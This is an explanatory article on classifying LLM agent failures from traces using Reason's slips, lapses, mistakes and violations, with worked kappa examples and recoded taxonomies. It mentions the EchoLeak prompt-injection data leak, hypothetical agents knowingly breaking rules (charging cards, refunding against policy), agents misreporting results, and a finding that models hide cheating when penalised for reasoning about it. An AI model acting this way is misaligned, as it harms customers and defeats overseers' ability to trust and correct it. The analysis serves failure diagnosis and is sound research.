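# How LLM agents fail, and how well their failures fit the categories of human error

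## Agents, traces and the four kinds of human error

An LLM agent is a large language model that works on a task in repeated steps. At each step it can call a tool, such as a database search or a web browser, and it reads the result before the next step. Companies use agents for recruiting, web browsing and maintaining cloud services, often with nobody watching each step. Since 2024, researchers have read thousands of logs of agent runs and sorted the failures into classes.

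Human-factors psychology, the study of how people perform and err at work, has an older way of sorting failures. Its best-known scheme comes from the British psychologist James Reason, who classified errors by what the person intended and knew. Comparing agent failures with these categories can help show whether agents fail in the ways people do. If they do, some of what aviation, medicine and nuclear power have learned over decades about reducing human error could apply to agents, though remedies that work on people may not help where the failures differ.

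### An agent changes a flight

In an invented run, a traveller asks an airline's support agent to move her flight to Lisbon from Friday to Saturday, keep her in an aisle seat and spend no more than €80 extra. A language model by itself only produces text. The ordinary code around it, called the scaffold, builds the model's prompts, runs its tools and controls what stays in its context, which is the text the model can see at a given step. Here the scaffold's first prompt contains the airline's rules (one of which forbids charging a card without the customer's explicit yes), a description of the available tools and the traveller's message.

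The model first writes a line or two of reasoning and calls the tool that looks up bookings. The scaffold runs the lookup and adds the result to the context. The model then searches for Saturday flights and finds three: the 07:10 for €120 extra, the 12:40 for €65 and the 18:05 for €70. It proposes the 12:40, the traveller agrees, and the model calls the tool that changes bookings. It reads the confirmation and tells her that everything is arranged. The trace is the full log of the instructions, messages, written reasoning, tool calls and tool results, in order.

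Now suppose the confirmation was for the 07:10 flight. To learn why, someone has to search the trace for the step where the run went wrong. This is easy in a run of five steps but harder in a long one, where the scaffold may also have cut or summarised early messages to make room. The traveller's price limit could then have been missing from the context when the model picked a flight.

Real traces are usually longer. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft Research study, collected 170 failed runs from 11 kinds of task. Some came from τ-bench, a test similar to the flight example, in which one agent handles retail orders for a simulated customer under a written policy. The median failed τ-bench run had 36 steps. In one trace from the study, the agent looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available, but a recount of the tool's output gave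 a different number. The customer could not have noticed the error, because only the trace holds both the claim and the data that contradict it.

An airline could also divide the job, with one agent talking to the traveller, another searching fares and a third changing the booking. This would be a multi-agent system, in which several agents with assigned roles work on one task by exchanging messages. Magentic-One, one of the systems in the Microsoft collection, has an orchestrator that directs specialised agents for web browsing, files and code, and its failed runs were up to 130 steps long. Multi-agent systems can fail when one agent hands work to another. If the first agent never passes on the €80 limit, the fare agent can do its own part correctly and still send back the wrong flight.

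### From traces to failure classes

A failure taxonomy is a defined set of failure classes that researchers use to label traces. Barke and colleagues built theirs by grounded theory, a method from sociology in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of fixing them beforehand. Three annotators read failed runs step by step. Wherever the agent stopped making progress towards a correct outcome, they noted the step, a cause, and an open code, which is a short description that stays close to the log. An open code for the flight run might be "called the change tool with a flight the customer had not chosen".

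The annotators compared each new code with the existing ones. They reused an old code where it fitted, wrote a new one where none did, and occasionally merged related codes into a broader class. They stopped when new traces no longer produced new kinds of failure, which grounded theory calls saturation. Then they froze the definitions, labelled the remaining traces and went back over the early ones. To check that the classes worked on unfamiliar material, they had kept 45 runs from other researchers' datasets out of the building stage and labelled these only under the frozen definitions. The process produced nine classes. Saturation depends on which traces have been read, so a new kind of task or a newer model can still produce a failure that no class covers.

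The 44 Magentic-One runs contained 295 failures, and an agent often recovers from an early one. The annotators therefore made a second pass to find each run's critical failure, which is the first one the agent does not recover from. Searching the wrong date is not critical if the flight agent notices and searches again, but using the wrong flight number in the final call is. The annotators gave each critical failure exactly one label. The work took 20 to 24 minutes per run and 62.5 hours in all.

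Labels are of little use if they depend on who assigns them. Panko (2008), in *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors*, which applies research on human error to office work, calls a scheme that different people cannot apply reliably "a failed taxonomy". The usual test is to have two or more annotators label the same items independently and then compare. A plain percentage of matching labels flatters them, though, because people who merely guess will also agree some of the time, a point that McHugh (2012) traces to the statistician Jacob Cohen. Cohen's kappa takes the lucky matches out:

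κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree. Pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each class. *Inter-Coder Agreement in One-to-Many Classification* calculates Pₑ by multiplying the two annotators' shares for each class and adding the products. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and a kappa of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

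Say that annotators A and B label 100 critical failures with two classes:

| | B: ignored instruction | B: misread tool output | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: ignored instruction | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| A: misread tool output | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| B's total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 45 + 35 = 80 failures, so Pₒ is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60.

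The correction for chance is largest when one class dominates. Suppose each annotator labels 90 of 100 failures "ignored instruction" and the other 10 "misread output". They both choose "ignored instruction" for the same 80 failures, but never both choose "misread output" for the same one. They still agree on 80 failures, but chance agreement is now 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, so kappa drops to about −0.11, meaning they agree slightly less often than expected by chance.

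Barke and colleagues report a mean kappa of 0.89 on 30 traces that all three annotators labelled. By a common convention, a kappa from 0.61 to 0.80 counts as substantial agreement and anything higher as almost perfect. *Classification and treatment of proximal humerus fractures*, a study of how consistently surgeons classify broken shoulders, uses these bands but acknowledges that they are arbitrary. Kappa measures only consistency, so three annotators with the same wrong idea of what an agent was doing would still score 1.

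### Reason's three questions

Classes such as "misread tool output" describe what a reader can find in a log. Panko, following the error researchers Senders and Moray, calls this kind of scheme phenomenological, meaning that it records how an error appears but not what caused it. Reason instead classified errors by the mental process that produced them.

Reason's interest in error began in the early 1970s when, while he was making tea, his cat howled for food and he spooned the cat food into the teapot (Darby, 2014, *Error Messages*). Both routines were so familiar that he could carry them out without attention, and part of one had got mixed into the other. His later working definition of error was a planned sequence of mental or physical activities that fails to reach its goal for reasons other than chance. By this definition, a pedestrian hit by falling space debris while crossing the road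 has not made an error, and neither has an agent whose booking system goes down in the middle of a run. Taxonomies of agent runs often include such events (the Microsoft one has a class for tools that cannot be reached), so not every class of agent failure is a class of error in Reason's sense.

Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, classifies errors by asking three questions. The first is whether the person had a prior intention to act. If not, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. The second is whether the actions went as planned. If not, the error was a slip or a lapse. If they did go as planned, the third question is whether they achieved what the person wanted. If not, the plan itself was at fault, and the error was a mistake. In everyday English, "mistake" also covers slips and lapses, but Reason uses it only for failures of planning.

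In a slip, the person has the right plan and remembers it, but does something other than what they intended. Reason's medical example is a physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5. In a lapse, the plan is also right, but the person forgets part of it, like a nurse who delivers a dose late. Neither has much to do with ignorance. Slips are most common in well-practised work in familiar places. About 40 per cent of the absent-minded ones are what Reason calls strong habit intrusions, where a frequent routine replaces the intended one. In 1982, for example, a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker along a route he normally drove in a single-decker. The top deck hit a low railway bridge and six people died.

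Types of mistake differ in what the person had to guide them. In a rule-based mistake, the person treats the situation as a familiar kind of problem and relies on a ready-made rule. The person may apply a good rule in the wrong situation, as when a family doctor sends home a feverish child with meningitis during a flu epidemic. The person may also apply a bad rule. Before the Clapham rail disaster, a technician rewiring a signal box habitually bent old wires back instead of removing them. Or the person may fail to apply a good rule that fits the situation. Reason's hospital example is a physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic dose for a patient with kidney problems.

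A knowledge-based mistake happens when a person faces a new situation, has no rule for it and lacks the knowledge to work out a sound plan. For example, a junior doctor gives an antibiotic to a patient with kidney disease without adjusting the dose, because the doctor does not know that kidney disease affects the dose.

Three of these four hospital cases end with a wrong dose, and no one could tell from the prescription alone which kind of error caused it. The same is true of a late dose, which is a lapse if the nurse forgot it but a mistake if the nurse misunderstood the schedule.

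The three questions leave out whether the person knew that a rule forbade the action. Reason (2008), in *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, says that the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 first drew his attention to this. The operators made a slip when they undershot the power level they needed. They then deliberately broke a series of safe operating procedures to finish testing a safety device. "Error" seemed the wrong word for those later acts, so Reason called them violations, meaning deliberate departures from a rule that the actor knows applies. Violations have several subtypes and are seldom malicious, since the person usually means to break the rule but not to cause harm. They are the fourth kind of human error, though strictly they are not errors. Reason classed both errors and violations as unsafe acts.

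They can be hard to tell apart. Someone who skips a standard procedure may have forgotten it, wrongly judged that it did not apply, or decided to ignore it. Reason acknowledges that such non-compliance can be both an error and a violation.

Much of this classification draws on earlier work. *Categorization of Action Slips* (Norman, 1981) examines roughly 1,000 incidents and defines a slip as an action other than the one the person intended. It counts forgotten intentions as slips, while Reason puts lapses in a separate class. *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (Rasmussen, 1983) distinguishes automatic performance, performance that follows stored rules, and reasoning about an unfamiliar system. Reason took his two kinds of mistake from this distinction.

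Any of the five classes could explain why the traveller has a €120 ticket for the 07:10, if a language model can intend, remember and know things in a sense that fits the scheme, which is open to dispute. If the model's reasoning settled on the 12:40 but the tool call carried the number of the 07:10, the error looks like a slip. If the model set out to respect the €80 limit and lost track of it along the way, the error looks like a lapse. It would be a rule-based mistake if the model followed a rule of thumb that stranded passengers want the earliest flight, which is sensible after a cancellation but wrong here. It would be a knowledge-based mistake if the model misjudged the price because the airline had just changed how it displays surcharges and nothing in the context explained the new format. It would be a violation if the 12:40 had sold out and the model noted that it needed her consent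 for another flight but charged her card anyway.

### What the classes are for

*Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008), a companion paper on spreadsheet errors, proposes that a distinction in any such scheme needs justifying if it does not lead to different actions. Reason's distinctions do well on this test. *Understanding adverse events* (Reason, 1995) argues that the types have different underlying mechanisms and so call for different methods of managing risk. Errors come from trouble handling information, while violations have to do with motivation.

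Safety regulators work on this basis. Against slips and lapses, the Irish Health and Safety Authority's *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances* recommends better-designed controls, checklists, independent cross-checks of critical tasks and fewer interruptions. Training is not on that list. The physician who wrote 5 milligrams already knew the right dose, so a course on dosage would not help, but a colleague's second look could well catch the misplaced decimal point. Rereading the prescription would not help the junior doctor, who wrote what was intended but did not know the fact about kidneys. The doctor with the wrong formula needs someone to correct it or explain when it does not apply. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum notes in *Managing human reliability* that training, discipline and reminders are the typical response to an error but do not work on every type.

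Violations need a different remedy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive advises employers to find out why people break a rule, make rules practical, explain the reasons for them and involve the workforce in writing them. Reason is doubtful about stiffer penalties and prefers procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job, so that people benefit from following them.

The classes also differ in how often people catch their own errors. Panko reports a 1984 study by Allwood in which students made 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About six in ten were execution errors, such as miscalculations, and the students caught 83 per cent of those unprompted. Skipped steps made up only 9 per cent of the errors, but the students caught none of them. As a result, skipped steps accounted for 29 per cent of the errors left at the end, the same share as execution errors. A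 count of errors by class can therefore mislead anyone who wants to know which errors will go uncorrected.

The equivalent remedies for agents are guesses by analogy. Code that compares each tool call with the stated plan might stop the slip, and a scaffold that keeps the price limit in the context at every step might prevent the lapse. Explaining the new fare display to the agent would supply the missing knowledge. The airline could stop the unauthorised charge by having the payment tool refuse any call without a recorded yes. These remedies help only if somebody can tell from a trace which failure took place.

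Even in medicine, Reason's scheme has needed an addition. *Prescribing errors by junior doctors*, a 2019 study, reports that researchers use his model more often than any other to categorise the causes of prescribing errors. The study used his slips, lapses, mistakes and violations, found that some errors fitted more than one category, and added another for communication errors. Reason's questions concern one person's intention and plan, but a ward team or a group of agents can lose a fact between two members who each did exactly what they intended.

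## What a trace must show before a failure can be given a human category

Reason's classes of error depend on what a person intended, remembered and knew. A trace contains only text and actions, so classifying an agent's failure as a slip or a lapse requires observable substitutes for intention, memory and knowledge.

### Stand-ins for intention, memory and knowledge

The closest thing to an intention in a trace is the agent's stated plan, which may be a line of reasoning before a tool call, an item on a to-do list or a promise to the customer. If an agent writes that it will issue store credit and then calls the refund tool, its action clearly doesn't match its plan. Some traces contain no plan, because nobody prompted the model for one or because the developer keeps the reasoning private. Readers of those traces can't tell whether the agent made a slip or followed a bad plan.

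An agent's counterpart to a stored intention is the text in its context and in any memory file where it keeps notes. The trace is better evidence of what was stored than psychologists usually have, because a reader can search the prompt at step 40 for the refund rule, while no one can check whether a late dose was still in a nurse's memory at noon. The trace must include that prompt exactly as the model received it, after the scaffold's cuts and summaries. Finding the rule there shows only that the model could have used it.

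A model that breaks a rule may not understand it, or may understand it but fail to apply it, so its knowledge has to be tested separately. The tester gives the same model only the rule and the facts of the case, in a fresh context, and asks what to do. To pass, the model has to apply the rule as well as recite it.

One such test is not enough, because the same model can succeed and fail at the same task. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models three times each through 73 simulated emergencies in two types of light aircraft. The models had no handbook or checklist, so they relied on their own knowledge of aviation. In 31 per cent of model-task pairs, the three runs included both a success and a failure. Depending on the model, between 44 and 89 per cent of the steps missing from its failed runs appeared in another of its runs of the same task. The tester should therefore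 repeat the question and report how often the model answers correctly, rather than a single yes or no for whether it knows the answer.

### Five questions in order

With these stand-ins, a reader can put five questions to the critical failure in a trace:

1. Did an agent err at all? If a service was down or a login page blocked the way, the failure gets no human category.
2. Did the action match the plan stated for that step? If the agent did something else, the failure is a slip. If it skipped a step it had planned, the failure is a lapse.
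3. Was the instruction still in the context? If it had been there earlier and was gone, the failure is a lapse.
4. Can the model state and apply the rule when someone asks about it alone? If not, the failure is a knowledge-based mistake.
5. Did the agent acknowledge that the rule applied and then depart from it? If so, the failure is a violation. If it misread the rule or followed a different one, the failure is a rule-based mistake. If it wrote nothing on the matter, the case stays undecided between the two.

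The easiest checks come first. Searching a log takes minutes, but testing what a model knows requires new runs, and the developer may have retired the model. The check for violations comes last because an agent can hardly defy a rule it could not see or did not understand.

A checklist that Barke and colleagues compiled by hand from their taxonomy helps with the opening question. One item is whether the trace shows an explicit sign of a connection fault, such as a timeout or a refused connection. Other items separate such faults from calls that a tool rejects for a missing field or bad syntax. The agent is responsible for a malformed call but not for a timeout, although it can still err in how it responds to one.

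If an instruction was never in the context, the agent could not have forgotten it, and the fault lies with the person or agent that should have supplied it. It seems fair to call the failure a knowledge-based mistake only if the agent could have looked the instruction up.

The other case is a planned step that the agent never carries out, even though the plan is still in its context. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason explains that a step can drop out during planning, storage, execution or checking, and he therefore predicts that omissions will be the most common kind of error. He counts forgetting an item in a plan as a memory failure, as when someone comes home to find the letter they meant to post still on the hall table. Calling the agent's skipped step a lapse follows that usage, although nothing has disappeared from the agent's context.

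Suppose a shop forbids refunds on clearance items and allows only store credit. A customer wants her money back for a $40 clearance lamp, and the agent refunds her card. The agent could have arrived at this forbidden refund in four different ways.

- The agent writes that the lamp is a clearance item and that it will issue store credit. It then calls the refund tool instead of the credit tool. This is a slip.
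- The customer first asks about two other orders, and the agent notes early on that it must check for clearance items before refunding anything. By the time she mentions the lamp, the scaffold has replaced the early messages with a summary that omits the rule. The agent plans a refund and makes one. This is a lapse, though the scaffold did the forgetting and the repair belongs in ordinary code.
- The rule is in the context, but the agent writes that the lamp is unopened and less than 30 days old, so a refund is due. That reasoning is right for ordinary stock. When a tester presents the clearance rule and the order record alone, the same model reliably chooses store credit. This is a rule-based mistake. It would be a knowledge-based one if the model also failed the separate test, perhaps because the order record marked clearance items with a code that nobody had explained.
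- The agent writes that the policy rules out a refund, adds that the customer is upset and the sum is small, and refunds her anyway. This is a violation.

### Sorting by stage instead of intention

The main existing adaptation of human-error research to agents avoids most of these questions. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a framework for investigating incidents, meaning events in which the use of an agent leads to harm. It has three groups of causes:

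- System factors are present before the agent starts work. They include the training data, the learning method, the developer's standing instructions and the scaffold.
- Contextual factors belong to the particular run, such as a vague request, a tool that limits how often the agent can call it, or a web page with malicious instructions.
- Cognitive errors come closest to the harm. They are failures of observation, understanding, decision-making or action execution.

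The groups form a causal chain, so one incident usually has causes in more than one of them. If an agent leaks private data after reading a malicious page that its scaffold failed to filter, the page is a contextual factor and the scaffold's failure is a system factor. Either the developer or whoever controls which sites the agent can visit could prevent a repeat.

The four kinds of cognitive error come from the nuclear industry. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for estimating how likely a control-room crew is to fail at a required action. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission developed the method with the Electric Power Research Institute, partly because analysts were reaching different estimates for the same event. IDHEAS has a fifth function, teamwork, which Ezell and colleagues leave out. Anyone applying their framework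 to a multi-agent system would probably want to add teamwork back.

IDHEAS suits traces because its failure modes, such as "key alarm not attended to" and "misread or skip step in procedure", describe a failure as an outside observer would. An analyst can use them without knowing what the operator meant to do. But the method assumes that operators trust and follow their procedures, so it partly leaves out deliberate violations. Ezell and colleagues have no separate class for deliberate violations either. If an agent knowingly broke a rule, their classification would probably group this with good-faith misjudgments as a decision-making error.

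An example from the framework shows how sorting failures by stage differs from sorting them by Reason's classes. A coding assistant has to add payments to a web application through Stripe, a payment company, and could fail at any of the four stages. The right-hand column below, which is not part of the framework, recodes each failure into Reason's classes.

| What goes wrong | Stage | Class by intention, memory and knowledge |
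|---|---|---|
| The agent overlooks an existing endpoint (an address where the application receives requests) and plans a duplicate | Observation | Lapse if it had read the file and the scaffold later dropped it; knowledge-based mistake if it never opened the file |
| It does not realise that subscriptions need code for recurring billing | Understanding | Knowledge-based mistake if it also fails a separate test; rule-based mistake if it passes |
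| It builds its own form for card details instead of using Stripe's safer components | Decision-making | Mistake if it judged the form good enough; violation if its instructions required Stripe's components and it acknowledged this |
| It leaves out error handling | Action execution | Lapse if it had planned error handling; mistake if it had not |

Every entry in the right-hand column depends on a condition, and checking it takes a full context log, a stated plan or a separate test. Sorting failures by stage takes less guesswork, but a reader often still cannot tell whether the agent failed to notice the endpoint or noticed it and missed its relevance. Liao (2015), in *Insights from Pilot Testing of the IDHEAS HRA Method*, found a similar limit when applying a draft of the nuclear method to five simulated crew failures. The method's structure reduced the room for subjective judgement, but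 some of its questions still relied on subjective descriptions.

The stage labels are easier to assign partly because they distinguish less. The label "action execution" covers both an agent that planned error handling but skipped it and an agent that never planned it. A final check against the agent's own plan might catch the first omission but not the second, where the agent needs a better instruction.

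Sometimes even the stage at which a failure occurred can be identified only from what the model wrote. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Ezell and colleagues could not tell from public information whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a legitimate request or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. In Reason's terms, the first could be a mistake and the second a violation. Ezell and colleagues list the model's reasoning among the records an investigator would need.

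Other agent taxonomies also tend to sort failures by where they appear. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) groups more than 60 named error categories from 27 papers into six clusters, which correspond to stages between an agent's reasoning and its actions. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) divides failures into reasoning, control flow and action. One of its reasoning classes, insufficient context, covers errors caused by essential information missing from the model's input. This is close to the test for a lapse, but the definition does not distinguish information the scaffold dropped from information nobody supplied.

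No published study appears to have sorted agent traces into all four of Reason's classes (slips, lapses, mistakes and violations). The closest, *OntoPret* (Ellis, Severyn and colleagues, 2025), draws on these classes, but to help machines interpret the behaviour of human co-workers. The recodings in the following sections are therefore original analysis, with no independent labels to check them against.

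### Missing intentions and unfaithful reasoning

The main objection to giving an agent's failure a human category is that a language model has no intentions and so cannot fail to carry them out. A related worry is that the reasoning a model writes may have little to do with what produces its actions. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues showed that irrelevant features of a prompt swayed models' answers and that the models' explanations did not mention them.

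Ezell and colleagues answer the first point by treating cognitive errors as an analytic category. The labels describe observable flaws in behaviour and suggest hypotheses about causes, without implying a human-like mental state. The same reply can work for Reason's classes if they are defined by observable behaviour. If "slip" means only that an action contradicted the plan stated just before it, a reader can check the label without deciding whether the model has such a state. Accident investigators also depend on what people say about their own minds. The bus driver who hit the railway bridge told the inquest that he had not been thinking of the bus as a double-decker, and nobody could verify that.

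The reply does not justify applying Reason's explanations to agents. He attributes many human slips to wandering attention during routine tasks. An agent that calls the wrong tool shows the same outward pattern, but the trace gives no evidence of the same mechanism.

How far written reasoning can serve as evidence depends partly on how its agreement with the model's actions is measured. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had three models play Texas Hold'em poker and compared the decision each model stated with the move it made. When the model gave its decision on a marked line, the two conflicted in 0.7 per cent of cases for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 per cent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When a simple program instead inferred the decision from free text, the apparent rate was 26 per cent for the Claude model and 22 per cent for the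 Gemini model.

The program caused most of that difference. A player might write that it could call but that raising is stronger, and the program often picked the wrong option. A careless annotator could make the same mistake and record slips that never happened, so a stated plan should count only when the agent clearly commits to one action.

The low rates suggest that slips of this kind are rare, at least for these three models playing poker. They do not show that the stated reasons caused the moves, because a justification made up to fit a move would also match it.

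More went wrong between the reasoning and the decision. In a further test, the Claude model had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify a call, the rule it was using and its decision. In one hand it put its chance of winning at 42 per cent and the chance it needed at about 17 per cent. Its rule was to raise whenever the gap exceeded 5 points, yet it called, saying the hand had only "marginal strength". Such misapplied rules made up 218 of the 653 errors that Wang could break down. All but one of them were more cautious than the rule required, which would be odd if the model simply could not compare two numbers. Telling the model to apply the rule mechanically cut the misapplications from 13.9 to 6.8 per cent of decisions.

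These cases show why the last of the five questions requires the agent to acknowledge that the rule applied. The model stated a rule and departed from it, but in that hand it never acknowledged that the rule called for a raise, so the failure is a rule-based mistake. If mentioning the rule were enough, the failure would be a violation, and so might many of the other 217.

A trace often shows no reason for a failure. Yuan and colleagues examined 557 failed runs by the four models in their flight study that returned reasoning text. The runs contained 1,580 separate failures, such as an unmet goal or a broken safety rule, and the text showed no reason for 990 of them (63 per cent). The weakest of the four models had 526 unexplained failures, while the two strongest had 109 and 114. The number of explained failures varied much less, from 117 to 164 per model. At least half of the two strongest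 models' failures were therefore explained, which suggests that better models may leave fewer cases undecided.

Missing or unfaithful reasoning affects some classes more than others. A reader can establish that the scaffold dropped a rule from the context, and a tester can measure whether the model can apply the rule, without trusting anything the model wrote during the failed run. Violations are the most affected, because the evidence for them is the model's own acknowledgement. Training can remove that evidence, since Baker and colleagues found in 2025, as Ezell and colleagues note, that penalising a model for reasoning about cheating on its task can lead it to hide the behaviour. If an agent breaks a rule it can apply and writes nothing about it, it may have overlooked the rule or ignored it. Counts of violations from traces are therefore likely to be too low.

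## Annotated traces of multi-agent systems: specification, coordination and verification failures

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), which many later studies use to label traces. Its 14 failure modes describe what a reader can see in a log. Some closely resemble Reason's slips and lapses, but the labelled traces often make the match doubtful.

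### From 150 traces to 1,642

The first 150 traces came from five open-source systems. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate a software company, with agents in roles such as programmer and tester. HyperAgent repairs bugs in code, AppWorld operates simulated apps such as Spotify and Gmail, and AG2 has agents solve maths problems in conversation. Six experts each spent over 20 hours reading the traces, which averaged more than 15,000 lines. They derived their failure classes by grounded theory, as Barke and colleagues later did. Three annotators then independently labelled five traces in each of three rounds, revising the definitions after each round, and their agreement reached a kappa of 0.88.

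For the full dataset, Cemri and colleagues used an LLM judge, a language model that labels traces in place of a human annotator. They gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions and some labelled examples, and it labelled 1,642 traces from seven systems. It could give one trace several labels. The published shares add up to 100 per cent, so they are shares of all labels and not of runs. (Other figures in the same paper give somewhat different shares.)

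The mix of traces affects these shares. ChatDev and MetaGPT supplied 760 of the 1,642 traces, while HyperAgent and AppWorld supplied 30 each. The models, which include GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2023 to early 2025. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, the weakest model, CodeLlama-7B, received about seven labels per run, compared with about 2.5 for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A weak model therefore adds more labels to the totals per run than a strong one.

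### The fourteen failure modes

| Failure mode | Share of labels | What the label means |
|---|---|---|
| **System design issues** | **44.2%** | |
| Disobeying the task specification | 11.8% | The agent breaks a stated requirement or constraint of the task |
| Disobeying the role specification | 1.5% | The agent steps outside its assigned role |
| Step repetition | 15.7% | The agent needlessly repeats steps it has completed |
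| Loss of conversation history | 2.8% | Recent messages drop out and the agent returns to an earlier state |
| Unaware of termination conditions | 12.4% | The agents do not recognise when they should stop |
| **Inter-agent misalignment** | **32.3%** | |
| Conversation reset | 2.2% | A dialogue restarts without good reason |
| Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% | The agent does not request more information when its data are unclear or incomplete |
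| Task derailment | 7.4% | The agent drifts away from the objective |
| Information withholding | 0.8% | The agent does not share something that could affect another agent's decisions |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% | The agent disregards what another agent has contributed |
| Reasoning-action mismatch | 13.2% | The agent's actions do not follow from its reasoning |
| **Task verification** | **23.5%** | |
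| Premature termination | 6.2% | The run ends before the agents have exchanged what they need or met the objective |
| No or incomplete verification | 8.2% | The agents leave out some or all of the checks on their work |
| Incorrect verification | 9.1% | The agents check their work inadequately and let errors through |

The three headings suggest causes that the labels cannot establish. An agent that disobeys the task specification is counted under system design, yet Cemri and colleagues say the reason could be a badly designed system, a poor request from the user or the limits of the model. The largest mode under inter-agent misalignment is a mismatch between one agent's reasoning and its own actions, and derailment can also happen to an agent working alone. Under that heading, only failing to ask, withholding and ignoring clearly involve a second party. Together they make up 9.5 per cent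 of labels, compared with 32.3 per cent for the whole heading.

### A failed phone login

The paper's main example of information withholding comes from AppWorld, where a supervisor agent holds the user's passwords and contact details, and each app has its own agent with access to that app's documentation. In this run, the supervisor told the phone agent to log in with an email address and a password. The phone agent opened the documentation, which stated that the username was the account's phone number. It tried the email address anyway, and the app rejected the credentials.

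The phone agent then reported that the credentials were incorrect and asked for the right username and password, without mentioning that the username had to be a phone number. The supervisor did not ask what was wrong with the first attempt. The logins kept failing, and eventually the task failed.

The two agents probably had everything they needed between them. The phone agent had seen the required format, and the supervisor had the user's contact details. Trying the email address was a minor error that a better message would have repaired. The critical failure was the report, because the run never recovered after it.

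The five questions from the previous section do not settle what kind of error the report was. The trace segment contains no plan to mention the phone number that the message could contradict. The documentation had only just entered the phone agent's context. The agent may not have understood what the supervisor needed to know, but only a separate test of the model could show this. The questions also cover only one agent at a time, but here the supervisor could have rescued the run by asking.

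### Recoding the modes

The table below lists the classes of human error that seem possible for each failure mode under its published definition. "Team error" means the failure lies in what passed between agents. "No error" means no agent did anything wrong. The recoding assumes that the judge used the mismatch label wherever an action contradicted a stated plan, so slips appear only under that label.

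| Mode and share | Possible classes | Reason | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disobeying the task specification, 11.8% | Lapse, mistake, violation, team error | The agent may have lost the requirement, misread it, knowingly ignored it or never received it | The prompt at that step, a separate test, any acknowledgement of the rule |
| Disobeying the role specification, 1.5% | Lapse, mistake, violation, team error | The agent may have lost, misread or ignored its role, or the roles may overlap | All the agents' role prompts |
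| Step repetition, 15.7% | Lapse, mistake, no error | The agent may have lost the earlier result, misjudged it or had good reason to check again | The prompt at the repeated step, and whether the situation could have changed |
| Loss of conversation history, 2.8% | Lapse | Earlier messages no longer guide the agent | Whether the scaffold removed them or the model overlooked them |
| Unaware of termination conditions, 12.4% | Lapse, mistake, no error | The agent may have lost or misunderstood the stopping rule, or fixed code may have kept the run going | The stopping rule and the source of each message |
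| Conversation reset, 2.2% | Lapse, no error | The agent may have lost its place, or the scaffold may have restarted the dialogue | The scaffold's own log |
| Failing to ask for clarification, 6.8% | Usually a mistake; also lapse, violation, team error | The agent treats incomplete data as sufficient, though it may have had an instruction to ask | The prompt, and whether another agent had the answer |
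| Task derailment, 7.4% | Lapse, mistake | The agent loses the goal or misreads it | The prompt, and a test of whether the model can state the goal |
| Information withholding, 0.8% | Team error | A fact stays with one agent when another needs it | What the sender knew about the receiver's needs |
| Ignoring another agent's input, 1.9% | Team error | A fact arrives but does not affect the decision | Whether the message was in the receiver's context |
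| Reasoning-action mismatch, 13.2% | Usually a slip; also lapse, mistake | The action contradicts the plan, skips part of it or misapplies a stated rule | A clear commitment to one action |
| Premature termination, 6.2% | Lapse, mistake, violation, team error, no error | The agent may have forgotten a step, thought it had finished, knowingly stopped early or cut off a colleague, or the scaffold may have ended the run | The remaining plan and the cause of the stop |
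| No or incomplete verification, 8.2% | Lapse, mistake, violation, team error | The agent may have forgotten the check, thought it unnecessary, knowingly skipped it or left it to a colleague | The checking instructions and who was responsible |
| Incorrect verification, 9.1% | Lapse, mistake, violation, team error | The checker may have lost a requirement, chosen a poor test, knowingly settled for one or lacked a colleague's information | The checker's prompt and its stated criteria |

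These entries give rough bounds on how common each class of human error could be. The lower bound adds up the modes that can belong only to that class, and the upper bound adds up every mode that might belong to it. For violations, the upper bound is 11.8 + 1.5 + 6.8 + 6.2 + 8.2 + 9.1 = 43.6 per cent. The upper bounds add up to more than 100 per cent because some modes count towards more than one class.

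| Class | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | 0% | 13.2% |
| Lapse | 2.8% | 97.3% |
| Mistake | 0% | 92.3% |
| Violation | 0% | 43.6% |
| Team error | 2.7% | 46.3% |
| No error by any agent | 0% | 36.5% |

The ranges are too wide to show which type of human error agents make most often. Lapses have the widest range because an instruction that drops out of the context can lead to almost any visible failure. MAST also doesn't separate rule-based from knowledge-based mistakes. A more lenient reading would assign the clearest modes to their nearest class: mismatches between reasoning and action to slips, lost conversation history to lapses, failures to ask for clarification to mistakes, and withheld or ignored information to team error. This would still classify only 25.5 per cent of the labels.

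The easiest way to narrow the ranges would be to look at what was in the context when an agent repeated a step or missed a signal to stop. Those two modes make up 28.1 per cent of labels. Cemri and colleagues' example of the second shows why the context matters. An AG2 assistant correctly explained that a problem lacked the information needed to solve it, and its partner replied each time with the same request to continue. If ordinary code sent that reply, no agent made an error.

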